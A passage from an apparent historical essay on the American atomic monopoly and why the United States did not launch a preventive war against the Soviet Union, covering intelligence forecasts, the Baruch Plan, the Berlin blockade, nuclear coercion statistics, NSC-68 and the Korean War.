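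Other evidence supported this. Meteorologists traced the air back to an explosion in the last days of August. The navy found debris in rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington. British aircraft picked up more of the cloud north of Scotland after an American warning. Without the warning, their next routine flight would have been on 14 September, which might have been too late. A panel including Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, reviewed the findings and agreed with them. On 22 September Vandenberg told the secretary of defence that he believed the explosion was a bomb, and Truman announced an "atomic explosion" the next day.

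*National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr, 2019) reports that the announcement evidently shocked the Soviet leaders, who had no idea that the United States could identify a nuclear blast from so far away. They had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to build more bombs. By late October the CIA had a new explanation for the explosion, which its *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) attributed to the top priority that Moscow had given the project, presumably since 1943.

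If the test had come a year earlier, before the flights were routine, the United States might well have missed it and gone on expecting a Soviet bomb in 1953. A president who then sent Stalin an ultimatum would have unknowingly threatened a country that already had the bomb. A bad forecast could therefore make an ultimatum more dangerous, as well as making it seem less urgent.

### Would the right date have changed anything?

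In *Nuclear Politics*, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue that attacking a rival's nuclear programme is rational only if the war would do the attacker less harm than letting the rival have the bomb. A forecast of how long the monopoly will last matters only when this condition holds.

Suppose a Soviet bomb would do the United States 100 units of harm. A war to prevent it would do 80 units if fought this year but 60 if fought next year, because the United States would have more bombs by then. If the government waits a year, and there is a chance *h* that the Soviet bomb arrives first, the expected harm is 60 × (1 − *h*) + 100 × *h*, or 60 + 40*h*. Waiting is better than attacking now as long as *h* is below 50 per cent. In the summer of 1948 the CIA's forecast implied that *h* was close to zero, so even a government that intended to fight would have waited. It would have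 reasoned the same way in the summer of 1949, and the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb, at the end of that August, before the government acted.

This is the best case for the view that the government simply misjudged the date, and it fits the stockpile's rapid growth in 1948 and 1949. But if the loss from war would be 120 in either year, attacking is worse than accepting a Soviet bomb whatever the value of *h*, so even a perfect forecast would not have changed the decision not to attack.

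Debs and Monteiro's theory implies that the Soviet Union belonged in this second group. They accept that a state could in theory secretly build a bomb that its rival would have attacked to prevent, but they say this has never happened. Since the Soviet Union did get the bomb, their theory implies that the United States would not have attacked even if it had correctly predicted the date. The general reason, according to Monteiro's *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, which summarizes an earlier article with Debs, is that a state without a powerful ally can build the bomb against its rivals' wishes only if it is itself strong. The Soviet Union is one of their cases.

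The Harmon committee had expected the Soviet army to advance into parts of western Europe even after a completely successful atomic offensive. This is a reason to think that attacking would have been very damaging, at least for America's allies. The argument would be circular if the only evidence of that damage were that the United States did not attack.

*Known Unknowns* (2014), an earlier paper by Debs and Monteiro, raises a different difficulty for the misjudgement view. It shows that when a state can see its rival's military investments, the threat of preventive war is enough to deter large ones. When the state cannot see them, the rival may be tempted to arm in secret, and fear of this may lead the state to attack without conclusive evidence. American intelligence could see very little. By March 1948 the CIA was claiming in its field reports that no useful scientific information was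 coming out of the Soviet Union. On this theory, ignorance could have made American leaders more inclined to strike, so explaining their calm requires assuming that they were also confident. The analysts were confident about uranium, but they had warned from the start that their estimates were "at best educated guesswork".

The people who expected a short monopoly generally did not want to use it either. Russell did, and his sense that time was running out was central to his case. But Franck's group, which expected the monopoly to last only several years, recommended international control. The British government, whose forecast put the first Soviet bomb two and a half years before the CIA's most probable date, did not press Washington for an ultimatum, though it also had more to fear from a war in Europe. Strauss prepared for an early Soviet test by promoting a way to detect it. Groves had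 raised the idea of destroying unfriendly countries' atomic plants, though he seemed to think a Soviet bomb would be a problem for another generation.

The official estimates had also always allowed for an earlier date. Readers of the July 1949 estimate knew that a Soviet bomb was possible within a year. A government determined to prevent it would have needed a plan to start a war by then, and would have been paying for the bombers. But the war plans were for a war started by the Soviet Union, and Truman was holding down the defence budget. When he learned in September that the forecast was wrong, the Soviet Union did not yet have enough plutonium for a second bomb, and he still did not attack.

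The mistake probably had more influence on how fast the United States armed than on whether it went to war. A government can more easily keep its defence budget small and tolerate a shortage of bombs if its rival seems four years away from building one. A correct forecast in 1947 might have given Truman more bombs by 1949 without making him any more willing to start a war.

The CIA's analysts also repeatedly advised in these years that Soviet moves, however menacing they looked, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury considers this judgement accurate and useful in restraining Western reactions. An official who accepted it had less reason to fear a Soviet bomb, whether it came in 1949 or in 1953.

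## The view that the monopoly was used, for less than domination

The United States did literally use its monopoly, although the explanations so far all assume that it did not. It dropped two atomic bombs on Japan within a month of the Trinity test. Truman warned after Hiroshima that more would follow, and Japan surrendered. In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), the political scientists Downes and Glaser list the cases since 1945 in which a government used a nuclear threat to force an adversary to act. The warning to Japan is the only one from the years of monopoly. They count it as a success, though they do not claim that the threat worked alone.

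Historians still argue about whether Truman also had Moscow in mind and, according to the National Security Archive, about how far he and his advisers saw "atomic diplomacy" as a "bonus" of using the bomb on Japan. Atomic diplomacy means using possession of the bomb to win concessions in negotiations, with or without an open threat. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, later said that the real target had been the Soviet Union. Whatever Truman intended in August 1945, his secretary of state tried atomic diplomacy in September.

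### Byrnes in London

The foreign ministers of the main allies met in London on 11 September to draft peace treaties with the countries that had fought alongside Germany. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes wanted to have "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket", according to a Department of Energy history. Byrnes expected Molotov to infer the threat and did not plan to make it openly.

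Stimson thought this was a mistake. On the day the conference opened, he told Truman in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) that he no longer believed the United States could use the bomb to pressure Russia into becoming a freer country. He wanted to approach Moscow directly and offer to stop all work on atomic weapons if the Soviets did the same. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". Before leaving for London, Byrnes had begged Stimson not to recommend international consultation on the bomb, according to minutes published by the U.S. State Department. Truman's cabinet discussed Stimson's plan on 21 September without enthusiasm. About 70 per cent of the public opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries.

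Stalin directed Molotov from Moscow by telegrams, which the historian Pechatnov found in Stalin's archive (*The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, 1999). Britain and the United States were refusing to make peace with Romania and Bulgaria until those countries had more democratic governments. At one tense moment in the conference, Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania, and the next day he added that the Soviet side should not fear a failed conference. On 27 September he ordered "complete adamancy", even if the Americans offered concessions. Molotov agreed the following day that failure was better than significant concessions to Byrnes (*Telegram from Foreign Affairs of the USSR, V.M. Molotov to the Chairman*, 1945), but he still hoped for a bargain if the Americans gave way on either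 the Balkans or the occupation of Japan. The Americans gave way on neither, and the conference broke up in early October without even a joint statement.

Pechatnov believes that Stalin was especially tough because he wanted to reduce the bomb's value as a bargaining tool. This is an interpretation, since the telegrams Pechatnov quotes never mention the bomb, but it fits what Stalin said elsewhere. Avey (2019), in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, quotes Stalin as calling blackmail unacceptable and explaining that "we therefore gave no grounds for thinking that anything could intimidate us".

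Stalin would probably have refused to give up Romania and Bulgaria anyway, because his army occupied both and he wanted friendly governments on his border. Much of the conference also stalled over procedure, after Stalin reprimanded Molotov for letting France and China join discussions of treaties that did not concern them. The bomb may have made Stalin even less willing to compromise, but it does not seem to have gained Byrnes anything in London.

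### The Baruch Plan

Byrnes came home with little faith in the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. In November he and Truman accepted a proposal by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, to seek international control of atomic energy through the United Nations. Bush wanted countries to open their laboratories to each other, then share knowledge about industrial uses under an inspection system, and finally give up atomic weapons. Byrnes asked him what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves answered the next day that it would keep making the explosive material for now. Once the talks reached a suitable point, the president could announce that the country would build no more bombs, and it could store the material for later use in power plants. The negotiations of 1946 broke down largely over what the United States would do with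 its bombs before an agreement took full effect.

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal led work on an American policy. Their report, which Oppenheimer largely wrote, started from a problem the military planners had failed to solve. Peaceful atomic plants use the same materials as bombs, so an inspector who found a uranium plant would have to work out what its owners intended. Acheson and Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own all uranium mines and plants and lease small amounts of material to governments. Any plant that a government ran for itself would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would gain only a limited lead and would alert the others.

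Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the policy to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. Acheson and Lilienthal disagreed with these changes. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Soviet proposal, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
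| Who would own mines and plants? | An international authority | An international authority | National governments |
| Who could block punishment? | No system of automatic punishment | Nobody | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
| When would the United States give up its bombs? | At some stage of a transition | After inspection and sanctions were working | First, before any system of control |

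The order of steps the United States proposed was dangerous for the Soviet Union, which would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The surveys would also have given the American air force target locations, at a time when its target folders were out of date and often wrong. If the agreement then collapsed, the Soviets would have lost years of work. The Soviet order was just as bad for the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs with no way to check whether anyone else was building them. Either way, one side had to act first and trust the other, but by the summer of 1946 the two sides did not trust each other.

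The Soviet government also objected to giving up its veto over punishments. The United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations, so without the veto they could have authorised punishment of the Soviet Union whenever they judged that it had cheated. Baruch reasonably answered that a country able to veto its own punishment would have little reason to obey. But he was asking Stalin to let a body in which Stalin expected to be outvoted decide whether to use force against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union declined to endorse the plan in December 1946, and the talks continued until 1948.

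Some historians, including Melvyn Leffler, have questioned whether the plan was a genuine attempt at cooperation. It did offer to give up the American monopoly eventually, which few governments with such an advantage would have considered. But it also left the United States as the only country with the bomb during the transition, and let the Americans decide when they were satisfied. Even Russell, who had been ready to threaten war over international control, later thought Stalin could be expected to refuse some of its terms.

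A better offer might not have worked either. Stalin had ordered his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke and did not slow it during the talks. Acheson and Lilienthal's version would still have required foreigners to run mines and factories inside a police state. A milder plan could probably have done no more than test whether Stalin would accept international control on any terms.

### The Berlin blockade

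The Soviet Union challenged the United States most directly in 1948. The Western powers were preparing to turn their three occupation zones into a West German state, which would take part in the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme to rebuild Europe. Stalin feared a revived Germany allied with his rivals. On 18 June the American military governor, Lucius Clay, told the Soviets that the Western zones were about to get a new currency. By 24 June the Soviet Union had cut the road, rail and river routes from those zones to Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. The Western powers had to either negotiate about Germany as a whole or find another way to supply more than two million people.

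On 15 July the United States announced that it would send sixty B-29s to Britain. Avey confirms Holloway's finding that these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and adds that American officials made little effort to pressure Moscow with them. Soviet intelligence probably knew that the gesture was empty. Even if it did not, he argues, Soviet leaders learned nothing new from the deployment, because they already assumed that the Americans would use atomic bombs in a war but would not start a war over a blockade.

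The American government was careful too. Clay wanted to send an armed convoy to Berlin by road. His superiors preferred an airlift, which left the Soviets to decide whether to shoot first. If his superiors had thought the bomb gave them control of the situation, they would have had less reason to avoid sending the convoy.

The Soviets did not shoot at any point in the crisis, even though their army could have taken Berlin quickly, and they made no preparations for a wider war. They never jammed the radars that guided the transport aircraft, and Soviet officers went on working with Western ones at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed the flights that were defeating the blockade. They also let food and coal reach the western sectors from their own zone. In October 1948 American intelligence officers believed that this trade still met the vast majority of those sectors' needs.

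In May 1949 Stalin gave up the blockade. In return, the Western powers agreed only to another meeting of foreign ministers, at which the Soviet Union accepted an obligation to keep the routes to Berlin open. They went ahead with creating a West German state. This was an American success, but Stalin sacrificed little by some of the Soviet restraint. At the start, officials on both sides doubted that an airlift could supply the city, so he could expect to win by waiting. By the time he knew that the airlift worked, he could stop it only by risking a war.

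### Why Stalin took the risk

If the bomb made Stalin afraid of war, it is odd that he began the blockade instead of waiting a year or two for his own bomb. Avey gives a general answer in *Tempting Fate* (2019), which includes his Soviet chapter. He notes that from 1945 to 2010 there were sixteen wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, and nineteen between two non-nuclear states. Since there have always been far more pairs of non-nuclear states, a nuclear monopoly has clearly not kept countries out of wars, although nuclear powers also tend to have more quarrels abroad than most countries.

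Avey argues that a government uses the bomb only if it expects the benefits to exceed the harms. The harms may include damage to allies, anger abroad, new enemies joining the war, and destruction of the thing it is fighting for. The benefits grow with the danger the government faces. A non-nuclear state can therefore challenge a nuclear one if it keeps that danger small enough, or makes the harms great enough, that using the bomb would not be worthwhile.

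A weak country can fight a nuclear power fairly freely because it can do that power little harm, while a strong one has to be much more careful. Wars under a nuclear monopoly should therefore occur mostly when the nuclear state is also far superior in conventional forces. The Soviet Union in 1948 was strong enough to overrun western Europe, but an invasion would have made Truman use the bomb. Berlin was a safer place to apply pressure because it was isolated, and taking it would not have threatened the other Western zones.

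Stalin also thought that doing nothing was dangerous. Molotov said just before the blockade that losing in Germany would mean losing the last war. The historians Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov conclude that Stalin would rather confront the only country that had the bomb than accept a divided Germany.

Stalin's behaviour elsewhere fits the theory. He was stubborn in negotiations but cautious about sending his army into new territory. In August 1945 he asked Truman for an occupation zone in northern Japan. Truman refused, and the Soviet command forbade its forces to send any ship or aircraft towards the island of Hokkaido. In 1946 Stalin withdrew his troops from Iran after a protest at the United Nations, and dropped his demand for a share in controlling the Turkish Straits after Turkey rejected it with American and British support.

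Avey admits that he has little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an atomic attack when they made their decisions about Berlin. He relies on their general fear of the bomb and on how well their conduct matches his theory. Stalin had other reasons for caution, since his country was exhausted and American industry could have outproduced it in a long war. The Soviets might have acted the same way if neither side had had the bomb.

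### What Moscow knew about the stockpile

Soviet leaders took the bomb seriously, although they pretended otherwise. In September 1946 Stalin told an interviewer that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war, but in private he called the bomb a "powerful thing". According to the diplomat Andrei Gromyko, Stalin's general staff worried about what the United States could do to Soviet cities with only ten or fifteen bombs. On 30 June 1948, six days after the blockade became complete and before any B-29s had reached Britain, the Soviet leadership approved new air defences, mainly for Moscow.

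Soviet intelligence seems to have known roughly how weak the American force was. The historian Vojtech Mastny concludes that its information was accurate enough to include the number of atomic bombs. The Soviets also obtained American and British contingency plans for a war in which the Americans would use atomic bombs, though it is unclear how much detail reached Stalin. If Mastny is right, the secrecy around the stockpile may have left Moscow with a better idea of the true figure than the American officers who were planning the attacks.

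An ultimatum in 1947 would have required Stalin to believe that the United States had many more bombs than it did. He apparently reasoned that the Americans had too few to win a war and so would not attack suddenly, which weakens the case for a bluff. But the small number did not make him feel safe in a war that began for some other reason, because the United States could have kept building bombs during the fighting. After the Soviet test he remarked that if his own bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on him.

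### Do threats from nuclear states work?

Byrnes's failure could have been bad luck or bad diplomacy. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) looked for a more general pattern in 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a country demanded some change and threatened force if refused. Some threats involved several countries, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

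They give the results in a later chapter, *Standoffs*.

| Comparison | Nuclear challenger | Other challengers |
|---|---|---|
| All threats: success rate | 20% | 32% |
| Only the challenger has the bomb: success rate | 16% | 33% |
| All threats, after adjusting for military strength, stakes and other factors: estimated chance of success | 29% | 41% |

The adjusted difference is not statistically significant, so these figures do not show that having the bomb makes threats fail, but they also give no sign that it helps. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by arguing that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing things such as territory or hostages, that using them would have severe consequences for the attacker, and that a country making a demand rarely has its own survival at stake. The target can therefore doubt that the attacker would carry out a nuclear threat.

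Their result could also arise if nuclear states made threats only in the hardest cases, where they would fail more often even if the bomb helped them. Sechser and Fuhrmann found, however, that 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or who governed a country, the issues that governments usually care about most, compared with 72 per cent for other states. A statistical model that estimated both the chance of a threat and its chance of success gave much the same answer.

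Not everyone accepts this. A summary of reviews in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* raises the objection that ambitious countries and countries in dangerous regions are more likely to build the bomb, which could distort the comparison. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Matthew Kroenig defends his own finding that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents tend to win crises. He uses a different set of crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85 per cent of them contain no coercive threat. The set also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, although Iraq had rejected the American ultimatum.

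Downes and Glaser object to both sides. They find that only six of 50 threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data involved a nuclear threat. The data therefore mostly show what happens when nuclear states make non-nuclear threats. Their own list has ten nuclear threats, of which three succeeded. They think that a nuclear advantage helps most when the target did not expect a nuclear threat, as in Japan in 1945. A target that expected one and entered the dispute anyway is probably determined to hold out. They keep this distinction in the published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. Stalin had been preparing for atomic blackmail since Hiroshima, so an ultimatum would hardly have surprised him.

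The statistics are only an indirect guide to the 1940s. The American threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists all date from 1961 or later, and Downes and Glaser treat the American position in Berlin as deterrence. So far as these collections show, the United States never backed a demand on the Soviet Union with a threat of force during the monopoly.

As a rough check on Russell, suppose that his ultimatum had a 16 per cent chance of success, the same as other threats made when only the challenger had the bomb. In the earlier example, the ultimatum would then lead to fewer expected deaths only if the chance of a later atomic war exceeded about 14 per cent, instead of 12.5 per cent. If the early war killed 200 million people, that chance would have to exceed 52 per cent, instead of 35. The 16 per cent figure may well be too high, because most of the threats in the data were about much smaller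 matters than control of a great power's weapons.

### An American guarantee for western Europe

The best evidence that the monopoly was useful is the alliance the United States built during it. On 4 April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of NATO. Each promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, though each could decide what help to give. The treaty did not mention atomic weapons, but the American promise depended on them. In March 1949 the British estimated that the West could muster ten divisions and some smaller units against a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 divisions in eastern Europe outside its own borders and well over a hundred more at home.

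The guarantee let western European governments spend on houses and factories what they might otherwise have spent on large armies. The United States gave them about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952. Most of the rebuilding, and nearly all of NATO's history, came after the Soviet test, so neither depended on the monopoly for long. But both began when the United States could promise to use the bomb without risking atomic retaliation.

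Sechser and Fuhrmann's method would miss this kind of use because it involved no demand. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their book, points out that a nuclear state can change the situation on the ground if others are too afraid of escalation to resist. The review applies this to Russia in Ukraine, but it also fits the Western powers' creation of West Germany. Soviet officials saw a West German state as a threat to their security, and their army could have prevented it. They tried a limited blockade instead, and accepted the new state when that failed.

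How much the bomb achieved depends on what Stalin would have done without it. American analysts thought he did not want a major war in any case. If they were right, the bomb did little to prevent an attack and mattered more because it reassured western Europeans, who could not be sure Stalin would not attack. Without this reassurance, their governments might have been less willing to join an alliance that Moscow opposed.

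The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and probably made Stalin hurry. He told his scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. The monopoly also brought world government no closer, since Baruch's international authority, which would have governed only one industry, was never created. It came closest to serving the aim of a political settlement on American terms, but only in the part of Europe that Western armies already held, where it probably helped the United States create West Germany, stay in Berlin and form an alliance. It gained the Americans nothing in Romania, Bulgaria and the other countries that the Soviet army occupied.

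## What happened once bombs were plentiful, 1950 to 1954

If a shortage of bombs was all that kept the United States from attacking the Soviet Union, war should have become more likely as the shortage eased, which it did quickly. *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) reports that in June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. At the planners' 48 per cent success rate, more than 140 of those bombs would have been effective, or two for each of Trojan's 70 target areas. The Soviet Union had exploded its first bomb only ten months earlier, and could have hit the United States only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into American harbours on merchant ships.

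Both countries built many more bombs over the next three years, but Dingman finds that the balance still favoured the United States in 1953. In March 1954 about thirty officers visited the headquarters of Strategic Air Command and saw its war plan. As MacKenzie describes it in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, 735 bombers would approach the Soviet Union from many directions at once and destroy its airfields and cities. Some of the visitors were clearly taken aback. In 1947 the command had 22 aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb.

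These years are therefore a rough test of why the United States had held back. If the only reason was a shortage of bombs, that reason weakened as the stockpile grew, but a government that did not want a war would have behaved much as before.

### How NSC-68 rejected war

On 31 January 1950 Truman backed research on a hydrogen bomb and asked for a review of American aims now that the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the small team that wrote the review. It reached Truman on 7 April as the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. *NSC 68* compared four courses: continuing existing policy, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies. It recommended the build-up.

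Nitze's team took the option of war seriously enough to set out the case for it. Supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the free world and was avoiding open fighting only because that suited it for the moment. Some added that the democracies would probably never mobilise enough strength to push back Soviet power except in a war. Nitze's team called this a powerful argument "in the light of history", but said the democracies would have to prove it wrong.

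NSC 68's practical objection to preventive war was that the United States could attack only with atomic weapons. It predicted that such an attack would be a powerful blow, but would not make the Soviet government surrender or stop its forces from taking most or all of Eurasia. It expected a long war to follow, which would destroy the free institutions of western Europe and cripple the region's ability to recover.

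The moral objection was that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans". Nitze's team thought that the public would probably support the war once it began, but that responsibility for starting it would be "morally corrosive". Many Americans would doubt that the war was just, or that their government had really tried to reach a peaceful settlement. These doubts would be more widespread abroad, especially in western Europe after a Soviet occupation. The United States would then find it hard to build a stable international order after winning, and would be little closer to defeating communism as an idea.

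Nitze's team wrote that these considerations ruled out an attack, and they put this conclusion after the moral objection, not the practical one. But the moral objection was largely about people's doubts about the war and the harm those doubts would do to the peace that followed. In discussing the war option, they never objected to killing Soviet civilians as such.

NSC 68 rejected preventive war but accepted pre-emption. If a Soviet attack was demonstrably on its way or about to come, the paper called for the United States to strike first if it could.

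NSC 68 dealt more briefly with an ultimatum, listing among the "present realities" that the United States was not prepared to use the threat of its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. By then Washington was also less interested in the agreement Russell had wanted. Nitze's team thought that international control of atomic energy alone would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, and might free the Soviet army to move against western Europe. They would also have insisted on limits to conventional forces, and perhaps on peace treaties with Germany, Austria and Japan and a Soviet withdrawal from eastern Europe. Stalin would have found an ultimatum on those terms much harder to accept than Russell's.

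Nitze's team wanted American atomic superiority to give the West time to rearm. They thought it would discourage a Soviet attack for the moment, but on existing plans they expected the danger to become acute in about 1954. In a passage reproduced by Air & Space Forces Magazine, they measured that danger by the number of bombs that would hit the United States. They assumed that 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs the Soviet Union sent would reach their targets, so a stockpile of 200 would put about 100 on the country and damage it seriously. Russell had started from a similar premise, that the West had a temporary lead over a hostile rival, but concluded that it should threaten war.

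The reasons in the paper may not have been entirely candid. *NSC-68*, a chapter in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, describes the document as partly political. Nitze hoped Truman would publish it to win support for a larger defence budget. He thought the country needed to spend about $50 billion a year on security, but left the figure out because other officials would not have agreed to a paper that included it. To argue for a long and expensive build-up, he had to show that a quick war would not do instead, and moral language suited a public audience. The practical objection is easier to trust because the Harmon committee had said much the same in secret a year earlier, when it was not advocating a build-up.

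### Matthews, Anderson and the broadcast of 1 September

Truman had still not approved NSC-68 when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The invasion frightened Americans, and two officials responded by calling for a larger war.

In a speech at the Boston Navy Yard in August, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", Gentile reports. Matthews acknowledged that this would reverse the traditional attitude of a democracy. The government disowned the speech.

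In an interview soon afterwards, General Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, removed him from his post. On 1 September Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast to the country, calling it a weapon of dictators. The broadcast is better evidence of his views than his memoirs. Gentile thinks Truman later read deterrence back into years when American planners were mainly preparing to win a war.

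Anderson's ideas were already known inside the air force. He had taken over the college in 1947 and often lectured there that the only defence against atomic bombers was to destroy the enemy's capacity to produce them. He taught this to officers for three years and lost his post only when he told the public. Vandenberg himself had recommended in 1948 that Truman consider carrying out the Broiler plan. The government punished Anderson partly to enforce its policy of containment and partly because he had spoken publicly. Bernard Brodie told him in a letter of 2 September that the affair had put his view to the nation far more forcefully than he could otherwise have done.

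### Atomic bombs and the Korean War

The war in Korea also gave the government an immediate reason to consider using the bomb. On the evening of the invasion, Truman asked Vandenberg whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could, but only with atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war, and Dingman notes that nobody in the room objected.

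Truman was more cautious about making threats. On 7 July Hillenkoetter, the head of the CIA, suggested asking the United Nations to approve the use of the bomb. Truman thought the Soviets were "seventy percent bluffers", but he would not make so open a threat. Two days later the Joint Chiefs set aside a suggestion to make atomic weapons available to General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the forces in Korea. They doubted his judgement, wanted to keep Europe the first priority, and were reluctant to use the bomb where it might not be decisive. Meanwhile, the government had ordered LeMay to repeat an earlier gesture by sending bombers to Britain. In 1948 American officials had doubted that the Berlin deployment did much good, but by 1950 they remembered it as a success.

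Nitze considered using atomic bombs in Korea that November, after China had entered the war. He decided against it because he thought an atomic attack would turn opinion in East Asia against the United States and force the Soviet Union to respond. He also thought the United Nations, under whose authority the troops were fighting, would never approve it. His biographer finds that he weighed all this dispassionately and did not regard the bomb as foreign to the American way of war. Although he had overseen the moral argument in *NSC-68*, in private he was thinking mainly about consequences.

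After Eisenhower became president in January 1953, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, gave China what he later called an "unmistakable warning" that the United States would use nuclear weapons unless the peace talks progressed. In 1956 he said one could fairly infer that the threat had worked. Dingman considers this claim doubly deceptive, because it drew attention away from Truman's own atomic diplomacy and from what American officials had actually done. Neither president used the bomb in Korea, although both thought they should be able to use nuclear superiority somehow.

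### How serious was the talk of preventive war?

Brodie had described the supporters of preventive war as a very small minority. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), a study of American strategy and the nuclear balance from 1949 to 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that preventive thinking was more serious and more widespread than people had supposed. A wasting asset loses value over time, as a military lead does when a rival is catching up. On this view, the temptation to use the lead should have grown after the Soviet test, when officials could see the lead shrinking.

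Some of the documents support him. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, by then chairman of the National Security Resources Board, sent Truman a memorandum asking whether anyone still doubted that the Soviets would attack when they were ready. He warned that on current trends they would have complete command of the world situation by 1953, if not 1952. Ojserkis, in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, quotes this as an example of that winter's panic. Anyone who believed the warning had a strong reason to consider a preventive war, though the quoted passage does not propose one. Eisenhower privately raised the question of preventive war in 1953.

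*War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) examines the question of preventive war over a longer period, from 1945 to 1955. That period includes the monopoly, and if talk of preventive war was just as common then, fear of a shrinking lead cannot have been its main cause. Groves, Burnham and the Bikini board had all raised ideas of this kind by 1947. In April 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had served on the Bikini board, strongly advocated a preventive war with heavy use of atomic weapons in a secret memorandum to the navy's General Board. In the memorandum, which Gentile found in Ofstie's papers, he also hinted at a surprise attack with bacteria if there was evidence that the Soviets meant to use biological weapons. The idea therefore predated the Soviet bomb and was not confined to the air force, though no service secretary voiced it in public until the panic of 1950.

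Even if Trachtenberg is right that many officials thought about preventive war, it never came close to being policy. A government preparing to start a war would have needed to know what a victory would be for, and the American government could not agree on that. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs asked for a clear statement of American aims in a global war. Nitze's staff drafted a paper, NSC-79, with three possibilities: a peace under American dominance (a "Pax Americana"), a world government, or a balance of power. The first was close to Burnham's aim and the second to Russell's. Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, stopped the work because he thought it would leak and cause a disaster for American policy.

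### What the new money was for

The defence budget is further evidence of Truman's intentions. In May 1950, nine months after the Soviet test and a month after he received NSC-68, he sent Congress the lowest military budget proposal of the postwar years. He also asked whether another half a billion dollars could be cut. The Soviet bomb had not made him want a larger force for any purpose, including a first strike.

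The Korean War changed this within weeks. Truman asked Congress for another $10 billion for the armed forces and $4 billion in military aid, most of it for NATO countries. In December he asked for $16.8 billion more. American military budgets nearly tripled in two years. Ojserkis argues that the war set off the build-up, but that the main cause of the build-up was the belief that the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces in Europe.

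Much of the money therefore went into correcting the weakness that had made a preventive war look so dangerous. The United States sent four divisions to join a new NATO command structure in Germany, and planned for a much larger army. It also paid for more atomic weapons plants and turned Strategic Air Command into a far more powerful force. If the danger to western Europe had been the only remaining objection to a preventive war, that objection should have weakened somewhat by 1954.

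### Could not, or would not?

These years contradict the simplest "could not" explanation, that the United States held back only because it had too few bombs. The American stockpile grew many times over, and the government still did not move towards preventive war. But other restraints grew as the shortage of bombs disappeared.

| | 1947 | 1950 | 1953–54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs | 13 | Nearly 300 | Many more |
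| Aircraft for an atomic attack | 22 | More than 260 | 735 bombers in the plan |
| Soviet atomic retaliation | None | A few bombs, more dangerous to Europe than to the United States | Serious damage to American cities possible |
| American forces in western Europe | Occupation troops | Occupation troops | Four divisions under NATO |
| War elsewhere | None | Korea, from June | Korea, until July 1953 |

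Even a few Soviet bombs mattered, because they could hit the allies whose airfields the United States still needed. When the Korean War began, the United States had no aircraft equipped for atomic weapons outside its own territory, and Strategic Air Command thought it would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission because it lacked forward bases and fuel overseas. By early 1953, Dingman notes, Eisenhower's advisers assumed that a Soviet attack would damage the United States and were discussing how much.

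The Korean War also weakens the test. It took troops and aircraft that the United States would have needed in a war with the Soviet Union, and it made Truman anxious to avoid a second front. But it made such a war look more likely to come anyway, which is usually an argument for striking first. The two effects may have partly offset each other.

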